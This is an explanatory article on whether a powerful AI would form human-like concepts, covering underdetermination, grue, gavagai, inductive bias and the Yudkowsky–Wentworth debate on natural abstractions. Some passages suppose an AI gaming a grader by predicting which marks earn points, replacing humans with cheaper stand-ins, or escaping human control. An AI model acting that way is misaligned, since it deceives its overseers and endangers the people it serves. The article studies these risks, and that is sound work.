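# Whether a Powerful AI System Would Interpret Shared Data as Humans Do

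## What it means for two learners to read the same data differently

Whether a powerful AI system would interpret shared data as humans do is a question in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people intend or value. The question arises because the same data can fit more than one rule, whether the learner is a person or a machine. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 8 with 16, because each term doubles the one before. But the formula n² − n + 2 also gives 2, 4 and 8 when n is 1, 2 and 3, and its fourth term is 14.

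The formula, which may look contrived to fit three numbers, also solves a geometry problem. MathWorld's *Plane Division by Circles* gives n² − n + 2 as the largest number of regions that n circles can cut a plane into. For one to five circles, that is 2, 4, 8, 14 and 22. Three circles in a Venn diagram make eight regions, counting the outside, and a fourth circle can add only six more. Someone who had spent the week drawing overlapping circles could reasonably answer 14.

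Even a fourth term of 16 would not settle which rule produced 2, 4, 8. *Maximal number of regions obtained by joining n points around a circle*, an entry in OEIS (an online encyclopedia of integer sequences), lists the most regions that can be made by joining every pair of points on a circle's edge with a straight line. The sequence begins 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31. Without the first 1, it matches doubling for four terms, then gives 31 instead of 32. A cubic formula also fits 2, 4, 8 and 16 but gives 30 next. In fact, some rule fits any fourth term x, since n² − n + 2 + (x − 14)(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/6 produces 2, 4, 8 and then x. The added piece is zero for the first three terms.

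Philosophers call it underdetermination when the available data fit more than one hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but the shopper could have bought one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, or several other combinations. Explanations can be underdetermined too. In an example from *Underdetermination in Science*, a man finds his balcony door open. He may have forgotten to close it, or the wind or his wife may have opened it. Each explanation would lead us to expect an open door, so finding it open doesn't show which one is correct.

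### Why more data may not settle a disagreement

Probability theory makes the point exact. Suppose Ann and Ben are both about to see the sequence and both consider only the doubling rule and the circle rule. Ann has met a lot of doubling puzzles, and before any numbers appear she puts the odds at 9 to 1 for doubling. Ben is the one who has been drawing circles, and he puts them at 1 to 4. Bayes' theorem, in its odds form, tells them how to update:

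odds after the data = odds before × (probability of the data if doubling is right ÷ probability of the data if the circle rule is right)

Both rules yield 2, 4, 8 with certainty, so the fraction is 1 ÷ 1. Ann remains 90% confident that the next term is 16, and Ben remains 80% confident that it is 14. Neither has reasoned badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* describes the theorem's central insight as the idea that data confirm a hypothesis whose truth would make them probable. Both rules meet that condition. Had Ann and Ben also considered "add 2 each time", the 8 would have eliminated it, and the two surviving rules would have become more probable in the same proportion.

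Suppose someone reads out the fourth term over a bad telephone line, on which a listener hears the right number 99 times in 100 and the rival number otherwise. Ann and Ben both hear 14, which is 99 times as probable under the circle rule as under doubling. Ann's odds go from 9 to 1 for doubling to 11 to 1 for the circle rule, and Ben's go from 4 to 1 for the circle rule to 396 to 1. Both now favor the circle rule after a single noisy observation, though a thousand repetitions of the first three terms would not have changed either's odds.

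So data settle a disagreement only where the hypotheses predict different things. More data usually help in ordinary life, but only when they happen to include such cases. Even these cases could not have led Ann to the circle rule if she had never considered it, because that amounts to giving it a probability of zero, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. She would have learned from hearing 14 only that something was wrong.

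New evidence settled, or nearly settled, one well-known rivalry in physics. Tulodziecki, a philosopher of science, cites the seventeenth-century contest between the particle and wave theories of light as underdetermined by the evidence at the time and resolved later. The particle theory predicted that light would travel faster in water than in air, and the wave theory predicted that it would travel slower. The physicist Foucault built an apparatus to compare the two speeds, and physicists took the result to favour waves.

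Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, pointed out that the particle theory of light made no prediction about water on its own. It needed further assumptions about how matter acts on light particles, so the experiment could not show whether the theory or one of those assumptions was false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two related cases from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed an unknown planet, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the orbit. A learner whose prediction fails therefore still has some choice about what to revise.

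It matters whether more data could settle an underdetermined choice, like the one between 14 and 16, or whether no possible observation ever could. Two famous twentieth-century thought experiments illustrate these cases, one for each.

### Grue: which words to carry into the future

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the colour word "grue" to challenge the idea that we learn simply by extending past regularities. Its definition depends on some future moment t, such as the coming New Year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines a thing as grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. A grue thing doesn't have to change colour at t, because the word sorts things by both their colour and whether someone examines them before t.

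Every emerald examined so far is green. They were all examined before t, so they are all grue as well. A gemmologist's notebook therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two generalisations conflict over the first emerald examined after t, which should be green under the first and blue under the second. One can define any number of words like "grue".

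Goodman argued that "grue" seems artificial only because we start with "green" and "blue" as basic words, and so have to mention a date to define it. Suppose "bleen" means blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so "green" would seem as contrived to that person as "grue" does to us.

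Grue goes further than the number sequence did, because it suggests that what counts as simple depends on the terms a learner already has, and past observations do not fix those terms. Choosing the simpler rule may therefore not break the tie, as one might hope it would with 2, 4, 8. Goodman's own solution was that we project "green" because people have projected it successfully many times before, a property he called entrenchment, and nobody has a record of projecting "grue". That describes fairly well what people do, but it gives little assurance that a learner with a different record would project the same terms.

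Green things look alike to anyone with normal colour vision, whatever the date, and this is probably a better explanation than entrenchment of why no child has ever learned "grue" by mistake. But it still explains the choice by something the learner brings to the emeralds, namely human eyes and a human brain.

### Gavagai: when use agrees and reference may not

The disagreement over grue becomes detectable at time t, but the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine described one that might never become detectable. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist doing "radical translation", working with people whose language has no known relation to any other. A rabbit runs by, and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist tries the word on many occasions and finds that the speaker agrees to it exactly when an English speaker would agree to "Rabbit", so it seems safe to translate "gavagai" as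 "rabbit".

Quine claims that the evidence does not establish that the word means "rabbit". It might apply to brief temporal stages of rabbits, to undetached parts of rabbits, or to the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits. The speaker would agree and disagree on exactly the same occasions under each of these translations. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a rabbit stage and a rabbit part.

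The linguist could next ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, or whether there are one or two of them here. Those questions would separate rabbits from rabbit parts if the linguist already knew which foreign expressions mean "the same" and "two". But the linguist has to work those out from the same kind of evidence, and can adjust their translations to fit either reading of "gavagai". If "gavagai" is translated as "rabbit part", the linguist can translate the phrase that looked like "is the same as" as "is part of the same animal as". A speaker who points twice at one rabbit will agree to the sentence under either translation. Quine writes that a linguist who settles on whole rabbits takes for granted that the speaker "is enough like us to have a brief general term for rabbits".

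Quine granted that the linguist can translate the one-word sentence "Gavagai" as a report that a rabbit is there, but he argued that what the word itself refers to remains open. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* separates this argument about reference from Quine's more ambitious argument that the translation of whole sentences is indeterminate too. Only the argument about reference matters for the comparison with AI systems. It adds to grue the point that even if two parties agree in every use of a word, their use doesn't rule out that they mean different things by it.

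The difference between a rabbit and a rabbit stage probably wouldn't cause a practical disagreement, because wherever there is one there is also the other. Another of Quine's examples is closer to the kind of disagreement that matters in practice. A novice and an expert in coins both believe that every American nickel with an Indian on the front has a buffalo on the back, and they agree about every coin that either of them will ever handle. If they were shown a doctored coin with an Indian on the front and something else on the back, the novice might conclude that there are two kinds of Indian nickel, while the expert would call it a fake. They already differed in how they would interpret such a coin, but ordinary coins didn't reveal it. In machine learning, the doctored coin would be called out of distribution, meaning that it is unlike the cases in the training data, so hypotheses that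 agreed in training can disagree about it.

Quine also allowed his linguist only behaviour as evidence. Researchers can measure what happens inside an artificial neural network as well as how it behaves, but it is disputed whether this extra evidence is enough to tell them what concepts the network uses.

### Where a learner's preferences among hypotheses come from

Data alone don't determine whether a learner chooses doubling or the circle rule, or green or grue. Machine learning researchers use the term "inductive bias" for whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over another that fits its data equally well. "Bias" is not a criticism here, since a learner without any would have no basis for predicting the color of the next emerald.

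To see where an AI system's inductive bias comes from, one has to know roughly how developers train it. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in a photograph or a sentence as a list of numbers, multiplies and adds these through many layers, and produces another list. In a language model, that list gives a probability for each word (more exactly, each fragment of a word) that might come next. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. A program compares each output with the right answer and computes the loss, a number that is larger the further off the output was. For language models, the loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. This is about 0.7 if the model gave that word a 50% chance and about 4.6 if it gave it 1%. The program uses calculus to find whether slightly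 increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with many more batches of examples. Developers then fine-tune the network by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as examples of helpful answers.

No one specifies a concept during training. Two networks that give the same outputs on the training examples have the same loss, even if they compute those outputs differently, so other features of the setup determine which one training produces.

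The architecture, meaning the layout of the calculation, limits what a network can represent and makes some patterns easier to represent than others. For example, a learner that can only fit quadratic formulas must continue 2, 4, 8 with 14, while one that can only multiply the last term by a constant must continue it with 16. The objective also matters. A network that learns to name the animal in a photograph can discard the background, but one that learns to fill in missing patches of the photograph cannot.

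The contribution of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, is less obvious. Suppose a tiny network scores the ripeness of fruit as a × redness + b × softness, with a and b as its only weights. In the training fruit, redness and softness are always equal, and the right score is equal to both, so any a and b that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Because the two inputs are always equal, each update changes a and b by the same amount. If both weights start at 0, training stops at a = 0.5, b = 0.5. If a starts at 0.8 and b at 0, it stops at a = 0.9, b = 0.1. The data, architecture, objective and final loss (zero) are the same in both runs, but the first network scores a fully red, rock-hard fruit (redness 1, softness 0) at 0.5, while the second scores it at 0.9.

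A few soft green fruits in the training set would have prevented this, which is why the selection of data matters so much. The order of the data matters too, because each stage of training starts from the weights the previous stage produced. Fine-tuning works on a network that has already formed most of its internal patterns.

A person comes to the same data with senses and expectations supplied by evolution, so a child does not have to discover from scratch that green things look alike. People can also use their bodies to run experiments. Someone unsure whether redness or softness marks a ripe fruit can squeeze one and bite into it to get the observation that decides between the two hypotheses. Teachers choose examples deliberately and correct mistakes as they happen. People also learn from far less text. Someone who read a book a week for sixty years would read about 3,000 books, or some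 300 million words at 100,000 words a book, while developers train large language models on trillions of words.

The results could still be similar despite the differences in this list. People wrote most of the text in question using human concepts, so a network that learns to predict it learns from material that human inductive biases have already shaped. How far this makes up for the network's lack of a body and a childhood is an empirical question.

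### Predictions, concepts and values

A learner's reading of its data is what it takes the data to show. People tend to conflate three levels of reading, but two learners that agree at one level may still disagree at the next.

Learners can differ in their predictions about future observations. Suppose two commuters have taken the bus only on the last four Mondays, and it was late each time. One expects it to be late on Tuesday too, while the other thinks the delays are specific to Mondays, and they can see who is right when Tuesday comes. The sequence 2, 4, 8 and the emeralds are cases of this sort, which are the easiest to deal with if there is time to wait for the answer.

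Learners can also differ in their concepts, the categories and hidden quantities they use to explain what they observe. Suppose two home bakers both expect their dough to rise overnight in a warm kitchen. The first thinks of yeast as a living thing that gives off gas, while the second has a vague idea that warmth swells the air in the dough. Their predictions match for years. Then, on a very cold day, the second baker puts the yeast in near-boiling water to wake it up, which the first knows would kill it. Conceptual differences thus eventually affect predictions in cases that neither baker has met before, though Quine's rabbit stages suggest that some might never show.

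Finally, two learners can differ over values, or what is worth pursuing. Suppose two gardeners find caterpillars on a row of cabbages. They agree that these are the larvae of white butterflies, that they will strip the leaves within the week, and that in a month there will be butterflies. But one gardener wants the cabbages and the other wants the butterflies, and learning more about caterpillars would not settle that disagreement. An AI system is a little different because its aims also come from training, through examples and ratings that people supply. Those data can fit more than one aim, just as three numbers can fit more than one rule, and inferring what people want from what they do raises further difficulties.

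Much of the disagreement about AI systems arises because people have different levels in mind, or differ on how closely these levels are connected. There are four main positions. The first is that a powerful AI would read the data differently from us because its inductive biases and training are so unlike a human's that its ontology, the set of concepts in which it describes the world, would also be unlike ours. Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis instead expect many kinds of capable learner, including humans, to come to use the same summaries because the world itself favours them. Some researchers try to prove this with mathematical objects they call natural latents. A third group grants that the concepts would be shared but holds that this would not settle the system's values, since it could understand perfectly well what people want and pursue something else. A fourth group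 doubts that the comparison is well posed, because people differ so much in how they divide up the world and in what they care about that there is no single human reading for an AI system to match.

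## The case that a powerful AI would read the data differently

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the best-known defender of the view that a powerful AI would have concepts unlike ours. In a list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, he wrote that "the AI doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". One of his examples was GPT-3, a 2020 language model in which he thought even someone who could see past the numbers would find little that translated into human thinking. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong about this, quotes the passage in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), a post that started a long discussion on the forum LessWrong.

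Yudkowsky and others have mostly made the argument in pieces. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. Reality underdetermines concepts. There are many ways to carve up the same data, and more than one of them fits.
2. An AI's architecture and training are unlike a human brain and a human upbringing, so its inductive bias will favour different ways of carving.
3. Human concepts suit human needs and limits. A system that predicts much better than people do will probably do it with other concepts.
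4. Training on prediction rewards correct predictions. It gives no extra reward for reaching them through human concepts.

So a powerful AI will probably describe the world in concepts that don't match ours, even if it learned from the same data.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about better prediction. Without that claim, it shows only that an AI's interpretation is not guaranteed to match the human one, and learners with different backgrounds sometimes reach the same interpretation anyway.

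### Many readings and a different starting point

The grue and gavagai examples strongly suggest that the same data can fit more than one set of concepts. In *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, Del Rivo adds the example of an alien who lands on Earth and forms concepts for what it finds. Things that stand out to us because of our needs or our brains might not stand out to the alien. Del Rivo then argues that if many sets of concepts would work, the human set is only one of them, so we shouldn't expect an AI to learn it unless we take steps to make that happen.

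That would follow if all the sets of concepts were about equally likely. But there are thousands of ways to walk from a house to the nearest shop, and nearly everyone takes one of two because the others are longer. Similarly, if some concepts are easier to use or more useful than the rest, many learners could settle on them however many alternatives there are. Del Rivo allows for this and thinks that some of our concepts are parochial and others much less so.

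An AI's inductive bias clearly differs from ours too, but it's less clear how much this matters. One reader of Wentworth's post asked whether two random people would have the same trouble with each other, since their brains differ and they attach different concepts to a phrase like "be helpful". Another reader answered that people share roughly the same brain architecture, so only unusual pairs would differ a lot. An AI, by contrast, might think about a task in terms of computing threads where a person would think about willpower. The first reader accepted that the gap between an AI and a person is bigger, but asked how big a gap has to be before it causes serious problems, which nobody has a good way to quantify.

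Image classifiers give some reason to think that a powerful AI might read data differently from people. An attacker can change a photograph so slightly that no person would notice and still make a classifier mislabel it, which suggests that the classifier relies on patterns people don't use. But such errors might come from how the classifier takes in pixels rather than from the concepts it forms.

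### Whether better prediction needs other concepts

People can keep only a few things in mind at once, and many of our concepts exist to save effort. A shopkeeper calls a morning "busy" because no one could remember where every customer stood. A system that could keep track of every customer might not need the word.

One of Wentworth's readers, who rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, argues that the human model of the world gets some of its predictions wrong and that a powerful AI would aim for a much lower error rate. This reader thinks that every ontology with a low enough error rate is very different from ours. The AI could still understand people perfectly well, in the sense that it could represent the flawed model they use.

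To make better predictions, though, a learner may only have to add to its old concepts rather than replace them. A physicist who knows that a table is mostly empty space still uses the concept of a table, and would be worse at everyday tasks like setting the table without it.

Del Rivo's answer therefore depends on the kind of concept. There may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people use, so once a system can do it reliably, its concept of a dog probably won't become more alien as it improves. We have much better concepts of fundamental physics than the ancient Greeks had, but not of dogs. Del Rivo thinks a system that surpassed human ability would very likely invent new physics and mathematics. It would also invent concepts for particular purposes, as people did with the pawn, which nobody would have thought of without chess.

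Summaries also save computation. Someone could in principle work out the path of a cannonball from quantum mechanics, but classical mechanics takes far less calculation. Wentworth argues in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that this advantage pushes many kinds of neural network towards the same summaries. A good summary keeps only the information relevant to distant things, so a system can use it to predict them without passing along huge amounts of detail. Only a system with practically unlimited capacity could do without summaries, and he doesn't expect real systems to come near that any time soon.

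AI systems also have limits, but these differ from human ones. A system that can follow a thousand customers at once might still need summaries, though more detailed ones than "busy".

### Olah's conjecture about models that pass human level

In 2019, Chris Olah led a team at OpenAI working on interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. He had a guess about when a model's concepts would start to diverge from human concepts. Evan Hubinger described it that year in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, warning that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's views. Olah commented that it was pretty accurate.

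As Hubinger reports Olah's theory, very simple models are easy to understand because anyone can read off what each number in them does. Somewhat larger models are much harder to understand because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused approximations. With more capacity, the concepts become crisper. Olah's example was that InceptionV1, an image classifier, is easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue until models reached about human level. After that, he thought, their concepts would stay crisp but become more and more alien.

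This was an early conjecture, and the evidence for it covered only the part of the curve where models were getting easier to understand. When someone asked where AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go better than any human, would fall on the curve, Olah said that he could only speculate without looking inside it. He supposed that it must have abstractions that human players lack, but he hoped that people could understand them with effort. He expected the abstractions on the later part of the curve to be very useful to anyone who could absorb them, but increasingly hard to absorb. This is a much milder idea of "alien" than Yudkowsky's, since a graduate course in topology is alien to most people in the same sense.

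Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post, found even the evidence about image classifiers weak. He granted that better classifiers appear to use concepts close to ours, but pointed out that nobody can say much about those concepts with confidence without knowing how the network constructs them. When researchers search widely enough for the image that most strongly activates a given neuron, they get bizarre pictures that don't look like anything, so they may have misjudged what the neuron represents. He also doubted that a familiar concept would be easy to find, since neuroscientists struggle to recover even the concepts people share from the wiring of a brain. Go players had learned a lot from watching the programs' moves, but Filan knew of no new Go knowledge gained by looking inside the programs.

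Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, reached nearly the same view before he had seen Olah's. In *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* (2020), he guessed that systems ten times more intelligent than us would probably still use concepts we can understand, and that only much stronger systems would find better concepts that are alien to us. He hoped to leave the problem of overseeing those stronger systems to the ones we could still understand.

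Both versions seem to assume that concepts lie along a single line, with ours somewhere in the middle, so an improving AI has to pass through ours. If concepts can vary in many directions, an AI could go from below human level to above it without using human concepts. Del Rivo's distinction between dogs and physics also suggests that each kind of concept has its own curve. Some vision models have since moved further from human perception as they became more accurate, although they are not better than people at seeing in general.

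### Models that learn from human text

The obvious objection to this whole argument is that people produced the data. Knowing what people mean by "love" and "tax" helps a model predict the next word of a love letter or a complaint about a tax bill, so training on prediction could indirectly reward learning human concepts.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book's central claim is that if someone builds superhuman AI, we lose control of it by default. They respond to the argument about human data in the book's online supplement, under the heading *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?* (LLMs are large language models).

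Yudkowsky and Soares ask us to imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict each drunk in a bar. She may become very good at acting drunk without becoming drunk herself. Suppose someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions. They would soon learn to avoid any adjustment that made her drunk, since she might then confuse one drinker with another. Yudkowsky and Soares think a language model is in a similar position. It has to predict many different writers, which requires different machinery from being one of them.

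People sometimes predict each other by sharing a feeling. To guess what an angry friend will do, you can let yourself become a little angry and see what you feel like doing. Yudkowsky and Soares say this works because people have the same basic brain structure, so one brain can serve as a template for another. A language model starts with nothing like a human brain, so they expect it to learn some other way to predict anger during training.

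The example of the actress is a good argument that a predictor need not be in the states it predicts, but it is no reason to think the predictor lacks human concepts. The actress has to understand drunkenness, Alice's grudges and Carol's jokes better than most people in the bar do. If anything, she has the drunks' concepts without being drunk. The point about templates bears more directly on concepts, because a learner that can't use itself as a model of anger has to build the model from something else. But novels and advice columns are full of people explaining why they got angry, and a model built from those could be fairly close to the ordinary concept.

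Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that developers no longer train models on prediction alone. Newer models also learn from maths problems and from another AI's ratings of their answers. Developers could train a model to act kindly too, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it would take a further argument to show that its inner workings had come to resemble its kind behaviour.

*Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* concludes that a sufficiently advanced system trained to imitate humans would very likely not take control of humanity and then cause or allow human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. This argument doesn't depend on the system's inner workings, so its concepts could be very different from ours as long as it imitates humans accurately. Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute that the imitation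 stays accurate in situations unlike the training data. The argument also doesn't cover systems that developers have trained to do more than imitate.

### If human concepts do not translate

Wentworth considered what he would believe if he gave up the natural abstraction hypothesis but kept his other views. He began with the extreme case, in which no one can faithfully translate human concepts into the AI's ontology at all. In that case, he says, we could not give the AI human values or even get it to follow instructions reliably, since it would have no faithful counterpart to the words in them. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would keep whatever met its own idea of "humans", and it might replace us with something that met that idea just as well but needed fewer resources. Interpretability would offer rough clues at best.

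He grants that this version is oversimplified. He expects instead that a translation exists but is very long in the AI's internal language, so developers would need great precision to instil it. Suppose the human idea of a person takes 30 yes-or-no choices to specify in the AI's terms, and the training examples settle 20 of them. That leaves 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ideas that fit the examples, and only one of them is ours. If the idea took 21 choices, the same examples would leave only two.

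Wentworth says that a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable if natural abstraction basically fails. He gives Yudkowsky about a 10–20% chance of being basically right that it does.

### An AI that models people as quantum fields

One reader argued that language models already talk to us about our concepts, so a smarter system could surely understand them, and the only question would be whether it wanted to act on them. Wentworth replied with a thought experiment about an AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields. Its model contains people and, in a sense, their concepts, because it simulates the fields that people are made of. But the AI never uses those concepts in its own thinking, so we would have to spell out any instruction to it in terms of quantum fields.

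The reader objected that such an AI would build human concepts when it needed them, just as physicists ignore relativity when they answer a school mechanics question. Wentworth, playing devil's advocate, asked why it would do so. The AI could instead simulate the effects of each sound its loudspeaker might make, then choose the one that would achieve its goal. To pass an exam, it could predict which marks on paper would lead the grader to award a point, without ever considering what the question meant.

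Wentworth argues that the AI's way of thinking matters even if it does everything as well as a system that understands us, because it does well by its own version of the goal. Suppose we ask it to optimise a company in a way we would accept after long deliberation. In unfamiliar cases, its idea of what counts as the company, or as accepting, could be very different from ours. The reader suggested that the AI could check by predicting how a person would answer the question "Does this count as the company?" Another participant granted that this works while there is a real person whose answer the AI can predict. Otherwise, the AI has to fall back on whatever it learned to use as a stand-in for a person's approval, which may not resemble that approval at all.

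Someone else then argued that a model able to predict a philosopher's words must be able to recover the philosopher's views on, say, moral philosophy. If the AI uses quantum fields because they gave the best predictions of the next word, and its training text includes the philosopher's books, then it has repeatedly had to work out the philosopher's opinions from the fields.

The reply is that developers cannot identify the AI's internal representation of the philosopher and tell the AI to defer to that person. They can only reward the AI when its words match the philosopher's. It may have learned to predict the sound waves at one spot in a lecture room, or the contents of the computer memory that stored the book. Those predictions match the philosopher's words while the philosopher is in the room or the book is in memory, but afterward the AI would be predicting irrelevant sounds or data.

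Developers would probably notice a failure this crude, because they routinely test models on text held back from training and would lose money on a model that did badly on new books. But this check requires someone who knows the right answer, so it is much less useful when a system faces a decision that the philosopher never considered and that no one overseeing the system can judge.

The thought experiment shows that an AI could in principle predict people without using their concepts. It doesn't make this likely, because nothing we can build could simulate a person as quantum fields, let alone a world. A system with limited capacity needs a shorter way to predict a philosopher than tracking every particle in her brain, such as "she thinks lying is always wrong." So a good predictor of human text would probably learn something like the philosopher's views, though this doesn't settle whether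 it would use them to make its own decisions.

### Modelling a concept and using it to choose

Another reader argued that an AI whose concepts were completely alien to ours would be less dangerous than it sounds. If it couldn't understand what we want, it couldn't understand our science books either, and would have to rediscover electrons through slow experiments. An AI that shared enough of our concepts to use our science would probably also understand our values.

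In a comment on Wentworth's post, Yudkowsky expects an AI's concepts to differ from ours more in some areas than in others. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects more divergence in concepts involving actions, and the most in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on facts about the mind that uses them. One of his examples is "easy to understand". Nothing in the environment is easy in itself, and an AI without anything like effort might sort problems by which of seven methods solves them. He considers human values heavily reflective, along with corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. If he's right, an AI could use all our physics and still have no close match for what we care about.

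Several readers doubted that values would be so hard to find. One of them argued that what people do depends on what goes on inside them, just as their values do, so an AI that has to predict what people do will probably represent their values fairly explicitly, including the values they fail to live up to. Students' mistakes on a maths problem are easier to predict if you know the right answer, and people's muddled attempts to say what they want are similarly easier to predict if you know what they mean.

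The same reader saw little reason to expect the AI's own values to be related to the ones it represented. Wentworth came back to Yudkowsky's comment a year and a half later and drew a similar distinction between modeling a concept and using it to choose what to do. He thinks many kinds of mind might need the concept "easy for a human to understand" to predict humans, though he isn't confident of it. But he doesn't expect an AI to use the concept internally as a person does. An AI could predict that a person will slow down or give up when a proof is hard to understand, without anything in its own workings slowing down or giving up for the same reason.

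Even an AI that wanted to use our concepts would have to decide what they were. One reader compared people to a thermostat. We can say that a thermostat wants the temperature to match its setting, but nothing in the thermostat determines whether that means the temperature of its sensor, the room or the whole world. A superintelligent AI might find us just as ambiguous. Unlike a thermostat, people can answer questions about what they meant, but the AI would have to interpret those answers too.

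Yudkowsky suspects that ontologies are not his main disagreement with Wentworth. He is more worried that current training methods can't reliably point an AI in any direction its builders choose, even if its ontology includes a reasonably short translation of what they want. Wentworth replied that they probably don't disagree much about that, since he doesn't expect those methods to do it either.

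## The case that capable learners arrive at the same concepts

Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis hold that few other sets of concepts would serve a learner about as well as human ones do. If they are right, an octopus, a person and an AI system that all have to deal with rocks will probably each form something like the concept of a rock.

Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three claims in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021):

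1. Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system itself contains everything about it that matters far away.
2. Human compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
3. Convergence: many kinds of mind learn and use roughly the same summaries.

The first claim could be true without the others. The world might have good summaries while people mostly use different ones that suit human needs and body size. AI systems might then arrive at the same concepts as each other without sharing ours.

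### What still matters far away

A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but anyone who wants to predict the rest of the gearbox needs only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. An engineer can likewise describe a resistor by its resistance and ignore the positions of its molecules. Wentworth also imagines early scientists studying how fast a sled slides down a hill. Billions of things could conceivably affect the speed, including the phase of the moon, but the scientists can get a consistent speed by controlling about a dozen.

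AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, uses "far away" to include conceptual and causal separation as well as distance in space. Even in space, which distances count as far away depends on the system, since a few centimetres may be far away from a fly.

Chaos is one major reason details stop mattering. Suppose someone knows where a billiard ball is to within a billionth of its width, and each collision multiplies the error by ten. After nine collisions the error is as wide as the ball, and the original measurement no longer helps predict where the ball will go next. But if many balls bounce around a closed box without losing energy, their total energy, their number and the volume of the box all stay the same. Those quantities are still useful for prediction much later, and the ideal gas law is based on them.

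Some systems can't be summarized this way. A reader a thousand miles away may depend on every letter of a printed contract. This doesn't refute Wentworth, who claims abstractability only for most physical systems, but language models learn from texts, where small details often matter far away.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) cite babies' ability to learn a word from a handful of examples as evidence that people share concepts before they talk about them. If a word could stand for any selection from just twenty objects in a room, it would have 2²⁰ possible meanings, or about a million. Each time a parent says whether the word applies to another object, the baby can rule out half of the remaining meanings, so the baby would need to hear this for all twenty objects. Babies need far fewer examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings beforehand. This is good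 evidence that people share concepts, but people also share a brain design, so it's weaker evidence about AI systems. Wentworth and Lorell also cite similarities between separately trained neural networks, including the work behind the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that different networks converge on a common picture of reality.

Wentworth proposed using detailed simulations to test abstractability and human compatibility. A researcher would simulate a realistic system, calculate what information about one part reaches distant parts, and check whether it fits in a small summary that people would recognise. To test convergence, they would train several networks on an environment with known summaries and look for those summaries inside the networks. Wentworth eventually wanted something like a thermometer for abstractions, which anyone could point at an environment to read off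 its natural concepts. Even the first step needed new algorithms, because calculating the information by brute force would take far too long.

He expected the work on convergence to involve proving theorems. In an early comment on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a reader warned that such a theorem might need conditions on the loss and on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, which can differ from a human's. The theorem would then apply only to learners with similar losses and inductive biases.

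*Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 critique, distinguishes Wentworth's claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from his mathematical description of those abstractions. The description could be wrong even if the claim is true.

### Lewis on what words can mean

Philosophers had a similar idea before the debate about AI. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, David Lewis (1983) counts any class of things as a property, however miscellaneous, so properties "carve reality at the joints -- and everywhere else as well". For example, there is a property that belongs only to the Moon, the Eiffel Tower and every trombone. Any two things therefore share infinitely many properties, and sharing one is no evidence that they are alike.

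Lewis therefore picks out a small minority of properties as natural. Things that share them resemble each other, and they are the properties that affect what things can cause. Naturalness comes in degrees. Lewis expects physics to find the perfectly natural properties, perhaps including electric charge. Green is less natural than charge but more natural than grue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* counts consisting entirely of carbon dioxide as more natural than being a cappuccino. People have words for some fairly unnatural things, such as cappuccinos.

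Lewis used natural properties to answer an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which resembles Quine's about "gavagai" but covers a whole language. Suppose an interpretation of our words is correct as long as it makes our best overall theory true. If we may assign the words to anything we like, we can make any consistent theory true of any large enough world, and in countless ways. Our words would then mean nothing in particular. Lewis thought they obviously do, so he concluded that something else must constrain what they mean. He argued that the constraint comes from the things we talk about, because some are more natural than others and therefore more eligible to be what a word means.

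One of his examples is a cat called Bruce. A few steps behind Bruce there is always a cat-shaped chunk of matter, made up of whatever air and carpet is there. Bruce has a clear boundary, where the density and chemistry change abruptly, but the chunk does not. So Bruce is a much better candidate for what we mean by the name "Bruce".

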